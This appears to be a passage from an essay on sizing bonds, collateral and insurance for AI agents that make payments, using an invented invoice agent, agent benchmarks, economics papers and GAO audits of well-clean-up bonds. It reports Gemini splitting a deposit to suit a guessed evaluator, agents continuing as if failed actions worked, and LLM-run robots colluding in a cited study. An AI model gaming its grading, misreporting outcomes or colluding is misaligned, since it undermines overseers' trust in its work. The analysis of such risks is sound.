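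The test itself can also make results unrepresentative. In December 2025 the Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* withdrew one agent's results because its set-up file contained examples from the test. During the development of Bank-World, Gemini split a $204 credit into two deposits because it reasoned that "the evaluator" had to see two. The split did no harm, but Gemini was acting on a guess about the grading that it would have no reason to make in an accounts department.

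### Failures that nobody notices

A clean record may only mean that the checks were weak. One of Rupawalla's tasks was to divide $40,000 among three partners. All 32 attempts paid out exactly $40,000, so a check on the total would have passed them all, but in 15 of them one partner received $165 too much at the expense of the other two. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended cleanly after valid changes to the database, and that some agents carried on after a failed action as if it had worked. Even Huang and colleagues' dedicated benchmark checks only about ten points per workpaper, and they warn that a pass doesn't rule out errors elsewhere.

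If the checks catch only a share d of failures, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) provides one estimate of d. Automatic checks of agents' action logs caught a violation in 63.6% of the test runs that contained one. That share rose to 79.8% when the researchers changed the agents' software to record permissions and other details in a structured form. If d is 63.6% and the checks find no failures in 300 invoices, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.6%.

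A company can measure d for itself by planting errors. If staff slip 50 wrong payments into a test batch and the usual checks find 30 of them, d is about 60%, at least for errors like the planted ones.

### Evidence from other tasks, versions and tools

An agent's success on one task is a weak guide to its success on a similar one, so a deployer with no record of its own can learn little from a provider's record on refunds about how the agent would handle invoices. Li and colleagues used the same sandbox, prompts and style of grading for five kinds of business task, yet Kimi-K3 succeeded on 82% of attempts in retail and 41% in a bank's internal IT support. For Claude Opus 4.6 the range was even wider, from 69% in retail to 8% in car insurance.

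New versions of a model are usually better, but not on everything. In *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents on business-management software, moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 raised average success by 5.3 percentage points and pass^5 by 11.9 points under matched conditions. On Sierra's banking tasks, the best score rose from 25.5% with GPT-5.2 in March 2026 to 37.4% with GPT-5.5, and pass^4 more than doubled. But in Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58% of attempts and the older GPT-5.4 on 65%. The gap was widest in car insurance, where the newer model scored 16 points lower.

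The evidence on tools is more mixed. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra eight workpapers to complete with a mouse and keyboard, and it passed 50% of them, compared with 55% when it used typed commands. Eight tasks are too few to show that the difference is small. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement reports a much larger gap between text and voice. Text models without extended reasoning completed about 54% of tasks, while voice agents completed 26% to 38% on realistic phone lines. The voice agents ran on different models, so the channel accounts for only part of that gap.

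Known failures probably carry over to new versions more reliably than successes do. All four models in Bank-World charged the fee twice, which suggests that a new version may well do it too. A deployer should keep every case that an agent has failed and test each new version on all of them. If the new version passes, the deployer has learned something about those cases but little about others.

For successes, a reasonable approach is to add the old count to the prior at a discount. Suppose the previous version of the invoice agent made 1,000 clean payments and the company counts each as a tenth of a new one. The prior becomes Beta(1, 101), which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3% before the new version makes a payment. The one-tenth is a judgement, and none of these benchmarks measures what it should be. The discount should depend on how much has changed, and Rabanser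 and colleagues caution that even a minor edit to the prompt can alter an agent's behaviour. The company can judge how much has changed only if it has kept records, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends logging the model, prompts, tools, memory, checks, recovery rules and points of human involvement for every run.

### Failures too rare to count

Counting failures is a practical way to estimate the rate of small errors, but not the rate of a fault that sends five days of payments to the wrong accounts and costs the invented company $400,000. Suppose the company wants the expected cost of that fault to be no more than $80 a day, which is what ordinary errors would cost at a rate of 0.1%. The fault must then start on no more than one working day in 5,000. By the rule of three, the company would need 15,000 working days without the fault to support that claim, which would take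 60 years.

The company will have replaced the model many times by then. Pooling records with other customers doesn't solve the problem. Ten thousand customers would accumulate 15,000 clean days in less than two days, but if one bad update can hit them all at once, those two days count as little more than two observations. A Bayesian calculation doesn't help either, because the estimate after a clean year still depends almost entirely on the prior. A deployer that starts out believing the chance of failure is one in 5,000 will believe after that year that it is one in 5,250.

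Other industries set targets that no one could verify by counting failures alone. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would take three billion hours without such an error to support. Aviation standards therefore also regulate how engineers design and test a system, with stricter requirements where a failure would be worse. Agents have no equivalent standards yet, partly because researchers, as Rabanser and colleagues note, haven't agreed on how to classify agent failures.

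The company should treat the probability of the $400,000 fault as unknown and work on reducing the possible loss instead. A daily payment limit that the bank enforces would cap the loss whether the chance of the fault is one in 5,000 or one in 50.

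## Setting a bond that covers the damage

The company can decide how much money must be available to cover the $400,000 fault even if nobody knows how likely it is. A bond meant as compensation could equal a share of the contract price, the maximum credible loss, or a chosen percentile of the loss distribution with insurance covering losses above that percentile. For the invented invoice agent at full scope, these rules give bonds of $25,000, $400,000 and $5,600 respectively.

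### Three rules, three very different bonds

The contract price is the easiest starting point because both sides already know it and don't have to argue about failure rates or worst cases. At $1 an invoice, a year's contract for 25,000 invoices is worth $25,000. A bond for the full price, as in US federal construction, would pay for 31 bad payments, less than a third of one day's work. In construction, the price tracks the damage fairly well because a bigger building costs more to finish when the builder walks away, but an agent's fee has no such connection. If the company signed for three years instead of one, the bond would triple, although the agent could still misdirect only five days of payments before anyone noticed.

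A bond equal to the maximum credible loss can be calculated from the damage formula without a failure rate, which is the number the company is least able to estimate. But if the provider has to lock up $400,000 in cash that would otherwise earn or save it 10% a year, the bond costs $40,000 a year. The provider's entire income from the contract is $25,000, so it would have to charge $2.60 an invoice to have the same amount left after the cost of the bond. The estimate of the maximum loss can also be too low, since the loss could reach $700,000 if thieves empty the receiving accounts.

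Under the percentile rule, the bond covers all but the worst losses, and insurance covers the rest. At the earlier rate of one slip in 200 invoices, the agent makes an average of 2.5 bad payments in the five days before discovery. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events, the chance of seven or fewer bad payments is 99.6%, and the chance of six or fewer is 98.6%. The 99th percentile is therefore seven bad payments, or $5,600. An insurer would cover the remaining $394,400.

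| Rule | Bond | Part of a $400,000 loss that the bond leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Full contract price for one year | $25,000 | $375,000 |
| Maximum credible loss | $400,000 | None |
| 99th percentile of five-day losses | $5,600 | $394,400, which the insurer has to pay |

Insurance can be a much cheaper way to meet the percentile rule than a full cash bond. If the fault occurred once in 5,000 working days, or about once in 20 years, the insurer would expect to pay out about $19,700 a year, before its own costs and profit. The full cash bond costs $40,000 a year in tied-up capital, and the provider still bears the loss when the fault occurs. The insurer doesn't need to hold $394,400 for every provider, as long as the providers' faults are independent.

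But the percentile is unreliable for an agent because a small change in the chance of a rare fault can change it greatly. If each five-day period also carries a 0.5% chance of the $400,000 fault, the 99th percentile is still $5,600. At a 1.1% chance, it jumps to $400,000. Those chances correspond to one fault in four years and one in a little under two, and the company can't tell in advance which rate applies. The $5,600 also covers only one period. Slips at that rate would cost $100,000 over a year, so the provider would have to refill the bond about 18 times.

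If an agent handles other people's money, the deployer should probably require enough total cover for the maximum credible loss, then negotiate how much of it the provider posts and how much an insurer promises. The contract price doesn't indicate what either amount should be. A percentile can help divide the total, but the deployer should read the insurance policy carefully, since nearly 99% of the cover in this example depends on it.

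### One reserve for many customers

A provider with 10,000 customers like the invoice company would need $4 billion to give each a separate $400,000 bond, so it will prefer a single reserve that covers them all. If each customer has a 1% chance of a fault each year, as assumed earlier, and the faults are independent, more than 150 faults in a year are very unlikely. A reserve of $60 million, or $6,000 per customer, pays for 150 faults.

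If one bad update harms all 10,000 customers, the reserve covers 1.5% of their losses. Split equally, that gives each customer $6,000 towards a $400,000 loss. If the provider instead pays claims in full in the order they arrive, the first 150 customers recover everything and the other 9,850 get nothing.

Years without a claim are weak evidence that a reserve shared by many customers is adequate, because faults that affect many of them at once are rare. A deployer should ask how many customers the reserve covers and how much each would receive if they all claimed in the same week.

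The provider could set money aside for each customer separately, but that brings back the original expense. Limiting how many customers receive an update at once is cheaper. If the provider gives a new version to 150 customers and waits five working days before giving it to the rest, a fault that appears immediately costs at most $60 million, which the reserve can cover. This won't help with a fault that stays hidden until, say, the agent first processes an invoice dated in the new year.

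### How the Agentic Risk Standard works

Under the Agentic Risk Standard, which Hua and colleagues published in April 2026, the provider's collateral pays first and an underwriter pays the rest. In their running example, a user wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a $2 fee.

1. The user and the provider sign an agreement that fixes the task, the fee, the deadlines and the test of success.
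2. On the fee track, the user puts the $2 in escrow. The provider receives it only if an evaluator finds that the job meets the agreement, and otherwise the user gets it back.
3. On the principal track, the provider asks for the $10 it needs to do the job. The underwriter decides whether to back the job, and quotes a $0.20 premium for the user and $1 of collateral for the provider.
4. Once the user has paid the premium, the provider has locked up the collateral and the required people have signed, the system releases the $10.
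5. The agent exchanges the money and submits the bank's receipt. If the evaluator finds a failure that the policy covers, the provider can forfeit its collateral, and the underwriter reimburses the user up to the policy limit.

If the user rejects the premium or the provider refuses to post collateral, the job can go ahead without cover only if a person signs to accept the whole risk.

The standard doesn't prescribe prices. For their simulation, Hua and colleagues used these two formulas:

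**collateral D = M / (1 + exp(−s(p − m)))**

**premium = p × (M − D) × (1 + loading)**

M is the principal, and p is the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure. The collateral equals half the principal when p equals m, and s controls how sharply the collateral rises around that point. The loading is a margin for the underwriter's capital, running costs and profit.

For a $10,000 job with p = 0.15, m = 0.20, s = 10 and a loading of 0.2, the exponent is −10 × (0.15 − 0.20) = 0.5, and exp(0.5) is about 1.649. The collateral is $10,000 / (1 + 1.649), or about $3,775, which leaves the underwriter with $6,225 at risk. The expected loss is 15% of that, or about $934, and the loading brings the premium to about $1,120.

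| Estimated chance of failure | Collateral | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,301 | $104 |
| 15% | $3,775 | $1,120 |
| 20% | $5,000 | $1,200 |
| 40% | $8,808 | $572 |

The premium falls again for very risky providers because they cover most of the loss themselves. With these settings, even a provider whose agent never failed would have to post $1,192. A steeper curve removes most of that requirement but makes the collateral far more sensitive to the estimate of p. With s = 50, raising the estimate from 15% to 25% raises the collateral from $759 to $9,241. Few underwriters could tell those two failure rates apart for an agent with a short record.

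The formulas don't fit the invented invoice agent well. For a $1,500 payment with a 0.5% chance of failure, and the other settings as before, the collateral is about $187 and the premium about $7.90. The premium is nearly eight times the provider's fee, partly because the formula assumes that a failure loses the whole payment, whereas the company normally recovers 60%. If 500 payments could contain undiscovered errors at any time, the provider would have about $93,000 locked up in collateral. If all 500 went wrong, the company would depend on the underwriter to get most of its money back.

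### What the simulation found

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs. Half involved less than about $55, and the chance of failure averaged 15%. Each user roughly estimated that chance from 100 past jobs and bought cover if the expected loss was more than the premium. Providers agreed to post collateral 90% of the time when the amount was negligible, but 10% of the time when it equalled the full principal. When a provider refused, the user went ahead without cover half the time. The failure rates and the providers' willingness to post collateral are assumptions.

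In the first experiment, the underwriter knew every job's chance of failure exactly. As the loading rose from 0 to 1, the share of users who bought cover fell from 44.6% to 12.6%, and the reduction in users' losses shrank from 61% to 24%. With zero loading, the underwriter ended insolvent at −1,412. It finished at 3,419 with a loading of 0.1 and had its best result, 9,431, with a loading of 0.6.

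Hua and colleagues conclude that an underwriter needs a positive loading to survive. This is surely right, but the deficit of 1,412 is weak evidence for it. At zero loading, the premium equals the expected payout on every job, so the underwriter breaks even on average, and a single run can easily end in surplus or deficit.

Missing real risks did far more harm. An underwriter that missed all of them ended at −67,483. Because it estimated the chance of failure as zero, it charged no premium, and 82% of users took the cover. Underwriters that badly underestimated risk produced the largest reductions in users' losses, up to 91%. But the simulation keeps paying claims in full after the underwriter's money runs out, which no real underwriter could do. In practice, those users would find their cover worthless just when many of them needed it.

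The paper's figures for prevented failures are inconsistent. It reports a maximum reduction of about 19%, with an accurate underwriter, but also reductions of 40% to 42% with underwriters that overestimate risk. In either case, failures fell because demands for collateral stopped some risky jobs from going ahead. The agents didn't become more reliable, since the simulation holds each agent's chance of failure fixed.

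A more serious limitation for the invoice company is that the simulated jobs fail independently of one another. In the simulation, one bad update never ruins hundreds of jobs at once, so the results don't show whether an underwriter would survive a fault that empties a shared reserve. Hua and colleagues regard risk modelling as the bottleneck for their standard, and shared faults are probably the hardest part of it.

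### Clean-up bonds for wells and mines

Oil regulators have decades of experience setting bonds long before anyone knows what the clean-up will cost. The Bureau of Land Management, which sets these bonds on US federal land, held bonds worth an average of $2,122 per well in 2018, according to *Oil and Gas* (2019), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Cleaning up a low-cost well typically cost about $20,000, and a high-cost one about $145,000. GAO found that 84% of the bonds it matched to wells would not cover the clean-up even if every well were low-cost.

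The main reason was that 82% of the bonds were set at the legal minimum, which didn't rise with the number or depth of the wells. A company could cover all its wells with a single bond, and one bond covered 6,654 wells. At the nationwide minimum of $150,000, that bond would provide about $23 a well. The Bureau could demand more from risky operators, but only about 14% of bonds were above the minimum.

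These shortfalls overstate what the public has paid, since most operators clean up their own wells. In 2010 GAO reported that the Bureau had spent nearly $4 million on 295 orphaned wells since 1988, or less than $14,000 each. GAO's later cost figures come from estimates for bankrupt operators' wells, which may not be typical. Even so, the 2019 audit estimated the potential cost of orphaned and at-risk wells at about $46 million.

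State regulators have made the same mistake. *Managing Environmental Liability* compared bonds with plugging costs in 13 states and found that in 11 of them the bonds were too low to cover the average orphaned well. It suggests varying the bond with the factors that affect the cost, such as a well's depth and its distance from groundwater. GAO similarly describes a bond that grows with each new well and shrinks as the operator cleans up. For the invoice agent, the factors are pace, payment size and detection lag. The contract could therefore define the bond by the damage formula and require a new calculation whenever the company changes one of those inputs, instead of naming a sum that soon goes out of date.

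The Bureau has required financial guarantees before work starts on hardrock mines (gold and other metals) since 2001. In 2004 it held about $837 million, but GAO's *Hardrock Mining* (2005) found that this might not cover the clean-up and that some mines had no guarantee. By October 2017 it held $3 billion. GAO's *Hardrock Mining* (2019) explains that the US Forest Service held another $251 million but couldn't tell whether it was enough, because the necessary information was in more than 500 paper files. A deployer with dozens of agents could also be unable to tell whether its bonds are enough if each department negotiates its own.

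The largest gaps arose offshore, where the Interior Department waived bonds for companies that passed a test of financial strength. GAO found that the estimated cost of removing wells and platforms was $38.2 billion as of October 2015. The department held or required about $2.9 billion in bonds and other guarantees, and had waived about $33.0 billion. Opportune (2026), a consultancy, cites a federal figure of only about $109.1 million for offshore liabilities that companies have abandoned. However, $82.3 million of that relates to bankruptcies filed in 2023 and 2024, so the low losses of earlier years were a poor guide to later ones.

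Coal companies could guarantee mine clean-up with only their own finances behind the promise. In 2018, GAO recommended ending this practice (Environmental Protection, *GAO Recommends Eliminating Coal Mine Operators' Self-Bonding*, 2018). An agent provider's unsecured promise has the same defect, because a fault that hits all its customers could bankrupt the provider just when they claim compensation.

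Regulators have tightened the bonding rules for drilling since GAO's audit and may now loosen them. In 2024 the Bureau of Land Management raised the minimum bond for a single lease from $10,000 to $150,000 and the statewide minimum from $25,000 to $500,000, and it abolished nationwide bonds. It later gave operators until June 2027 to meet the statewide minimum. In June 2026 the Bureau's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026) proposed restoring the old minimums and asked whether to bring back nationwide bonds. In March the Interior Department had also proposed rolling back a 2024 offshore rule that required about $6.9 billion in new guarantees. Roughly $6 billion of that would have fallen on small businesses, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Interior proposes rollback of Biden-era offshore financial assurance rule*.

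### The cost to small providers

The Bureau justifies its proposal largely by the burden on small operators. It argues that many of them lack the credit to get a surety bond at a reasonable price, and that sureties often demand substantial collateral. Arscott (2025), in *Direct Testimony of Robert Arscott, Ph.D*, makes the economic case on behalf of New Mexico's independent oil producers. A cash bond costs an operator whatever it could have earned on the money, which can be 10% a year or more. The operator also has to pay for the clean-up before the state returns the bond, so it needs enough money for both at once. Arscott concludes that a bond below the expected cost of the clean-up can be better for society, because operators who abandon wells also risk their permits and their reputation. In New Mexico, operators have done about 95% of the clean-up work themselves.

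The federal estimates give the objection some support. WORC's *BLM Oil and Gas Rule Revision Could Devastate Parts of the Rural West*, a campaign group's attack on the proposal, quotes the Bureau's analysis. Lower minimums would save operators between $7.4 million and $15.2 million a year, while the Bureau and the public would bear costs of between $1.3 million and $3.0 million. Those costs leave out the harm from later clean-ups, which the Bureau didn't price.

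The problem may be worse for an agent provider. In the invoice example, a full cash bond costs more than the contract earns. A large technology company could absorb that cost, or persuade a surety to guarantee its work without locking up cash, but a start-up with a better agent might have to turn down the job.

But Arscott's point about reputation doesn't help the deployer recover $400,000, even though a provider may be more careful if it fears losing its good name. If the bond is smaller than the possible loss, somebody else has to cover the difference, and the contract should specify who.

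The best evidence on which firms bond requirements shut out of a market comes from Texas, which began requiring bonds from all oil and gas producers in 2001. Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. Renewal dates depended on when a firm had first applied, so Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, could compare similar firms that faced the rule at different times. About 6% of producers left the market immediately, almost 70% more than usual. Those that left were mostly small and were more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Among the firms that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 4% on average, while the largest 20% didn't change theirs.

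The damage also fell. Fewer firms left wells unplugged, and there were fewer blowouts and violations of water-protection rules. The published version, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), reports that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. So the bond did shut out small firms, but many of them had stayed in business by leaving their costs to others.

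This reply is weaker for AI agents. A surety in Texas could look at years of inspections and charge careful operators less. A new agent provider has no such record, so an underwriter can't easily tell a careful start-up from a reckless one and may refuse both. Boomhower also thought bonds above the Texas level might bring gains, so the study doesn't show what would happen if every firm had to cover its full potential damage.

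There are ways to reduce the burden without leaving the loss uncovered. The 2024 offshore rule let companies build up their guarantees over three years, according to the Interior Department. An agent provider could do the same if its permitted volume grew no faster than its bond. The bond should also rise gradually rather than jump at a threshold. Under a proposed New Mexico rule that Arscott describes, one declining well could have pushed an operator's bond from $400,000 to $1.5 million. The operator would then have good reason to plug the well early, and an agent provider facing a similar jump might turn down useful work to stay below the threshold.

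An automatic formula for setting the bond seems safer than the Bureau's preferred safeguard, a low minimum with regular reviews to raise the bond for risky operators. The Bureau tightened those reviews after GAO's criticism, and they may now work better. But it already had the power to raise bonds when GAO found most of them at the minimum, and a busy company is unlikely to review its invoice agent more diligently than the Bureau reviewed operators.

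The cheapest remedy is to reduce the possible loss, by narrowing what the agent may do or by finding mistakes sooner. Daily bank checks cut the invoice company's maximum credible loss to $80,000, which lowers the provider's cost of tied-up capital from $40,000 a year to $8,000, or 32 cents an invoice. That may still be too much for a start-up charging $1 an invoice, but the invoice company could reasonably agree to pay the difference, since it would otherwise carry the risk itself.

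## Setting a bond that deters careless or dishonest providers

A bond can cover the whole loss and still leave the provider better off cutting corners. Suppose the provider of the invented invoice agent has posted an $80,000 bond, equal to the maximum credible loss with daily bank checks. The provider would save $20,000 over a one-year contract by skipping most of its testing and monitoring. If the company has a one-in-five chance of catching it and claiming the bond, the provider's expected loss is $16,000, so it still comes out $4,000 ahead on average.

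### The deterrence condition

Let g be the provider's gain from cheating or skimping, q the probability that the deployer catches it and proves the violation, and B the bond. If the provider keeps the gain even when the deployer catches it, its expected profit from cheating is g − qB. Cheating doesn't pay when:

**B > g/q**

Money saved on tests is a gain of this kind, because nobody can make the provider go back and spend it. Stolen payments are different if the bank can reverse them. The provider then keeps the gain only if it escapes detection, so its expected profit is (1 − q)g − qB, and the condition becomes:

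**B > g(1 − q)/q**

For g = $20,000 and q = 0.4, the bond has to exceed $50,000 if the provider keeps the gain and $30,000 if it has to give the gain back.

| Chance of detection | Bond if the gain is kept | Bond if the gain is taken back |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| 40% | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 | $180,000 |
| 1% | $2,000,000 | $1,980,000 |

*ECO/CPO-DAG* (Cochinescu, 2026) derives both conditions for a system that penalises companies for contradictory supply-chain records. Because a fraudster has often installed the counterfeit part or banked the payment before anyone notices, the paper recommends designing for the higher figure unless detection reverses the gain, advice that seems right for agents too.

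The formulas assume that a careful provider never loses its bond, which is unrealistic for an agent that makes honest mistakes. For carelessness, q should therefore be the increase in the chance of forfeiture. If a careful provider has a 10% chance of forfeiting the bond and a careless one has a 40% chance, q is 0.3, and the bond has to exceed $20,000/0.3, or about $66,700.

Collusion can raise or lower the bond required. If two parties split the $20,000 and each posts a bond, each has only $10,000 to gain, and a $25,000 bond from each is enough at q = 0.4. But if one of them is the person who would have reported the fraud, q might fall to 0.1, and each bond would have to be $100,000. Cochinescu considers the second kind of collusion more dangerous.

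### Why the size of the damage doesn't matter here

Neither formula includes the deployer's loss, because the provider's temptation depends only on what the provider gains and how likely it is to lose the bond. A deployer should therefore calculate the sums needed for compensation and for deterrence separately, and require the higher one.

At full scope, the invoice agent's bond must be $400,000 to cover the damage but only $50,000 to deter the provider, so it should be set at $400,000. With daily bank checks and a one-in-five chance of detection, $80,000 would cover the damage, but deterrence requires a bond of $100,000.

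Insurance can provide most of the $400,000, but at least $50,000 should be the provider's own money, and no insurer should refund it.

The $50,000 is also the provider's total exposure, so it can be split across bonds held by several customers. If ten customers each hold a $5,000 bond and one untested update would forfeit all ten, the provider has $50,000 at risk. A fault shared across customers therefore makes small bonds a stronger deterrent, although it is very bad for a compensation fund.

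Deterring theft takes far more money than deterring carelessness. A dishonest provider that redirected five days of payments would take $750,000. Even with a 90% chance of detection, the bond would have to exceed $833,000 if the provider kept the money after being caught, and no provider earning $25,000 a year will post that. The company would do better to have its bank refuse payments to any account that staff haven't approved.

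### Providers with too little to lose

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and firms that can't pay in full for the harm they cause. Suppose a precaution costs an agent provider $12,000 and lowers the chance of a $400,000 loss by five percentage points. A provider that would have to pay the whole loss saves $20,000 on average by taking the precaution. A provider with only $100,000 can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves it just $5,000 on average and it has no financial reason to spend the $12,000.

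Such parties also take up risky activities too often, because their expected liability is smaller than the harm they can expect to cause (Shavell, 2005). A start-up might therefore offer to run payments when a company with more to lose would decline.

The deterrence formula gives a bond of $240,000 for this provider, which is more than it owns. A surety could guarantee the $240,000, but it could reclaim at most $100,000 from the provider, so the provider's incentive would hardly change. The surety would have to turn the provider away, supervise its testing, or get the provider's owners to promise repayment from their own assets.

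A minimum asset requirement may also keep out some poorer parties who ought to take part, as Shavell (2004) warns in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*. Compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, but weakens it if they can't. An insurer that reads a provider's test records before each release could charge careless providers more, but one that sees only a questionnaire probably couldn't.

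### Future business as a bond

A profitable relationship can partly substitute for a bond. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, asked how to stop officials from taking bribes. According to the study notes *Becker Stigler (1974)* (2016), a government can pay wages high enough to deter bribery and recoup the cost through entrance fees. The fee is in effect a bond that the official earns back by staying honest.

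Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, apply similar reasoning to companies that rent out computing power for generative AI and might skip some of the work. Their proposed system spot-checks results at random. A provider that fails a check loses its fee for the job, part of its stake and some future business. If it forfeits the whole stake, their condition amounts to:

**minimum stake = g/q − fee − value of the lost future business**

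For the invoice provider, g/q is $50,000. If the company holds the entire $25,000 fee in escrow and can withhold it, the bond only needs to be $25,000. If detection would also cost the provider $10,000 of later business, a $15,000 bond is enough.

Shi and colleagues also conclude that a small stake is enough once the lost business is worth at least as much as the cost saved. Their own formula contradicts this when checks are rare. If a provider saves $20,000 and has a 10% chance of being caught, deterring it requires a total loss of at least $200,000 (g/q) when it is caught. Losing a $25,000 fee and $20,000 of business still leaves $155,000 for the stake to cover.

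### When a good reputation makes theft more tempting

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) builds on research by Friedman and Resnick (2001) and others, which holds that reputation disciplines people less when they can easily replace their identity. An agent that trades through a blockchain account is an extreme case, because its owner can abandon the account and open another.

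The model treats the agent and its owner as one decision-maker. Customers decide how much business to entrust to the agent based on its average rating and the length of its record. In each period, the agent can work honestly, in which case it earns a fee and pays for quality and for the capital locked up in its stake. Or it can steal part of the money it handles, forfeit the stake, and start again with a poor reputation. A better reputation therefore gives the agent both more future income to lose and more money to steal.

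In an example based on the paper's settings, an agent earns 6% of the money it handles and could steal 70%. Starting again costs $5,000 and leaves it with $1,000 of business per period. The agent values each period's income 10% less than the previous period's, so a steady income is worth ten times one period's amount. Reputation changes so slowly that the volume of business stays constant unless the agent steals.

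| Business per period | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing and starting again |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $24,000 | $23,540 |
| $100,000 | $60,000 | $65,540 |

The agent stays honest while its business is small, but steals once its reputation brings in more than about $44,600 per period. A customer who chose it for its excellent record would therefore be choosing it when the risk of theft is highest. If the agent is more patient and discounts future income by only 5% per period, a steady income is worth twenty times one period's amount, and future fees outweigh anything it could steal.

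A stake of about $7,900 is enough to keep the agent with $100,000 of business honest, because the risk of losing future earnings provides most of the deterrence. If the agent ignored the future entirely, the stake would have to be about $61,000.

However, the model assumes that a thief always forfeits the stake. If the thief forfeited the stake only 40% of the time but lost its reputation every time, the minimum stake in this example would rise from $7,900 to about $54,000. A deployer should adjust the model's stake percentage for the chance of detection before using it.

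### When locking up capital works against the bond

An honest agent pays to keep its stake locked up in every period. In the example, capital costs 3% per period, which adds up to 30 cents per dollar of stake over the agent's lifetime. A thief loses the full dollar once, so the stake makes honesty more attractive. If the lifetime cost exceeded a dollar, a larger stake would make theft relatively more attractive to an agent with a lot of business.

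Gatta and colleagues prove that this never turns an honest agent into a thief in the slow-reputation case, provided capital costs less than the fee rate. An agent patient enough for the lifetime cost to exceed a dollar also values its future fees at more than everything it could steal. When detection is imperfect, the stake can stop helping much sooner. In the dollar example, no stake would deter a thief that forfeited it less than about 30% of the time, because each dollar staked would cost an honest agent 30 cents and a thief less.

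They don't address what happens when locking up the stake costs more than the agent earns in fees. A $400,000 cash bond would cost the invented provider $40,000 a year on a contract that earns $25,000. If a provider accepted those terms without raising its price, the company should ask how the provider expected to make money. A $50,000 bond would cost only $5,000 a year.

Gatta and colleagues also solved the model numerically for a grid of ratings and record lengths, and measured the share of combinations in which theft was profitable. That share generally fell as the stake rose and as agents became more patient. It was usually smaller when a thief had to start again under a new identity than when it could keep the old one with a damaged rating, because the old identity retained a long record. The simple relationship between reputation and temptation no longer held when reputation changed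 quickly. All the inputs are assumptions, so the results don't indicate how much theft to expect in a real market.

In Gatta and colleagues' model, a larger stake reduces the effort that even honest agents put into quality. The cost of capital makes extra business less profitable, so agents gain less from a better reputation. Gatta and colleagues recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft. But agents in their model never lose their stake for poor work. A larger performance bond that pays out for bad work could well improve quality.

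The deployer can make it harder for a provider to abandon its identity by contracting with a registered company instead of an anonymous account. Because a shell company with no assets is almost as easy to abandon as a blockchain account, the deployer can also find out who owns the company and ask the owners or a parent company to guarantee the bond.

### Adjusting the stake for weak checks and collusion

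Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose a blockchain economy in which every agent traces back to a human owner, who bears the penalties. They calculate the stake as:

**stake = gain / (chance of detection × share of the stake forfeited)**

In the paper's central case, an agent could gain $100,000 by submitting work that looks correct but isn't. Three other agents check the work. Each has a 12% chance of colluding, and each honest checker has a 50% chance of spotting the problem. Detection is impossible if at least two checkers collude. Overall, the chance of detection is 80.5%. An agent that is caught forfeits only a third of its stake, so the stake must be about $376,000, or 3.76 times the gain, to deter cheating. If the agent forfeited the whole stake, about $124,000 would be enough.

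| Checking arrangement | Chance of detection | Stake for a $100,000 gain |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent checkers | 93.4% | $324,000 |
| Three independent checkers | 80.5% | $376,000 |
| Three checkers that always agree | 48.0% | $631,000 |

Checkers running on the same model are likely to miss the same problems, so they could come close to the last row. Adding more copies would then cost money without improving detection much.

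Even the central figure is probably too low. Ruan and Zhang count a problem as detected if one honest checker spots it and honest checkers are in the majority. But their system accepts work that two of the three checkers approve, so a single objector is outvoted. If detection requires two objections, the chance of detection falls to about 41%, and the stake rises to about $738,000.

No stake deters an attack that the checks can never detect. Ruan and Zhang give the example of an agent that produces the right output but wastes computing resources, and they recommend other controls for this case, such as limits on use.

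Locking up $376,000 for a day costs about $103 at 10% a year, while running the agent might cost a dollar or less. The paper acknowledges that this could concentrate the work among wealthy operators, and suggests that smaller ones might pool their stakes. It also recommends tripling the calculated stake as a safety margin, which would make the concentration worse. The collusion and detection rates are assumptions. The stakes in the prototype would deter only gains below about ten cents.

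### Whether a bond can motivate an agent

An AI agent has nothing of its own to forfeit, but it can still respond to a penalty described in its instructions. In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) put language models in charge of ten simulated robots that could collude to monopolise tasks or block one another. Robots that colluded could lose a deposit, and any robot that reported the others could collect a reward.

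With no deposit, the models always colluded. At the least random setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding when the deposit reached 1,000, ten times the pay for a task, and DeepSeek-V3.2 stopped at 2,000. But without the reward for reporting, DeepSeek's collusion rate rebounded to 53% at a deposit of 4,000. A larger penalty doesn't reliably produce better behaviour, even in a simulation built around payoffs.

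The experiment also concerns deliberate choices. An agent that reads an account number from the wrong line hasn't weighed the consequences, so mentioning a $50,000 bond in its instructions is unlikely to make it read more accurately. This is a sound objection to any scheme that relies on the agent's own fear of loss.

It is much weaker against a bond that the provider posts. Individual errors may not be deliberate, but the provider chooses how many invoice layouts to test, whether to monitor payments, and whether to release an update to every customer at once. Suppose that $20,000 of testing a year would cut the invoice agent's error rate from 0.5% to 0.1%. Over 25,000 payments, the number of bad payments would fall from 125 to 25, and their cost from $100,000 to $20,000. A provider that has to reimburse every bad payment would therefore save $80,000 by spending $20,000 on tests.

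The bond can't deter the remaining 25 errors. It only compensates the company for them, and the provider will probably recover the $20,000 by charging 80 cents more per invoice.

A provider can also protect its bond by making failures harder to prove. It might delete logs, dispute claims or define a "bad payment" very narrowly. The company should therefore keep its own payment records. A bond may also fail to influence the provider's decision-makers, for example if a manager earns a bonus for releasing on time while another department pays the claims.

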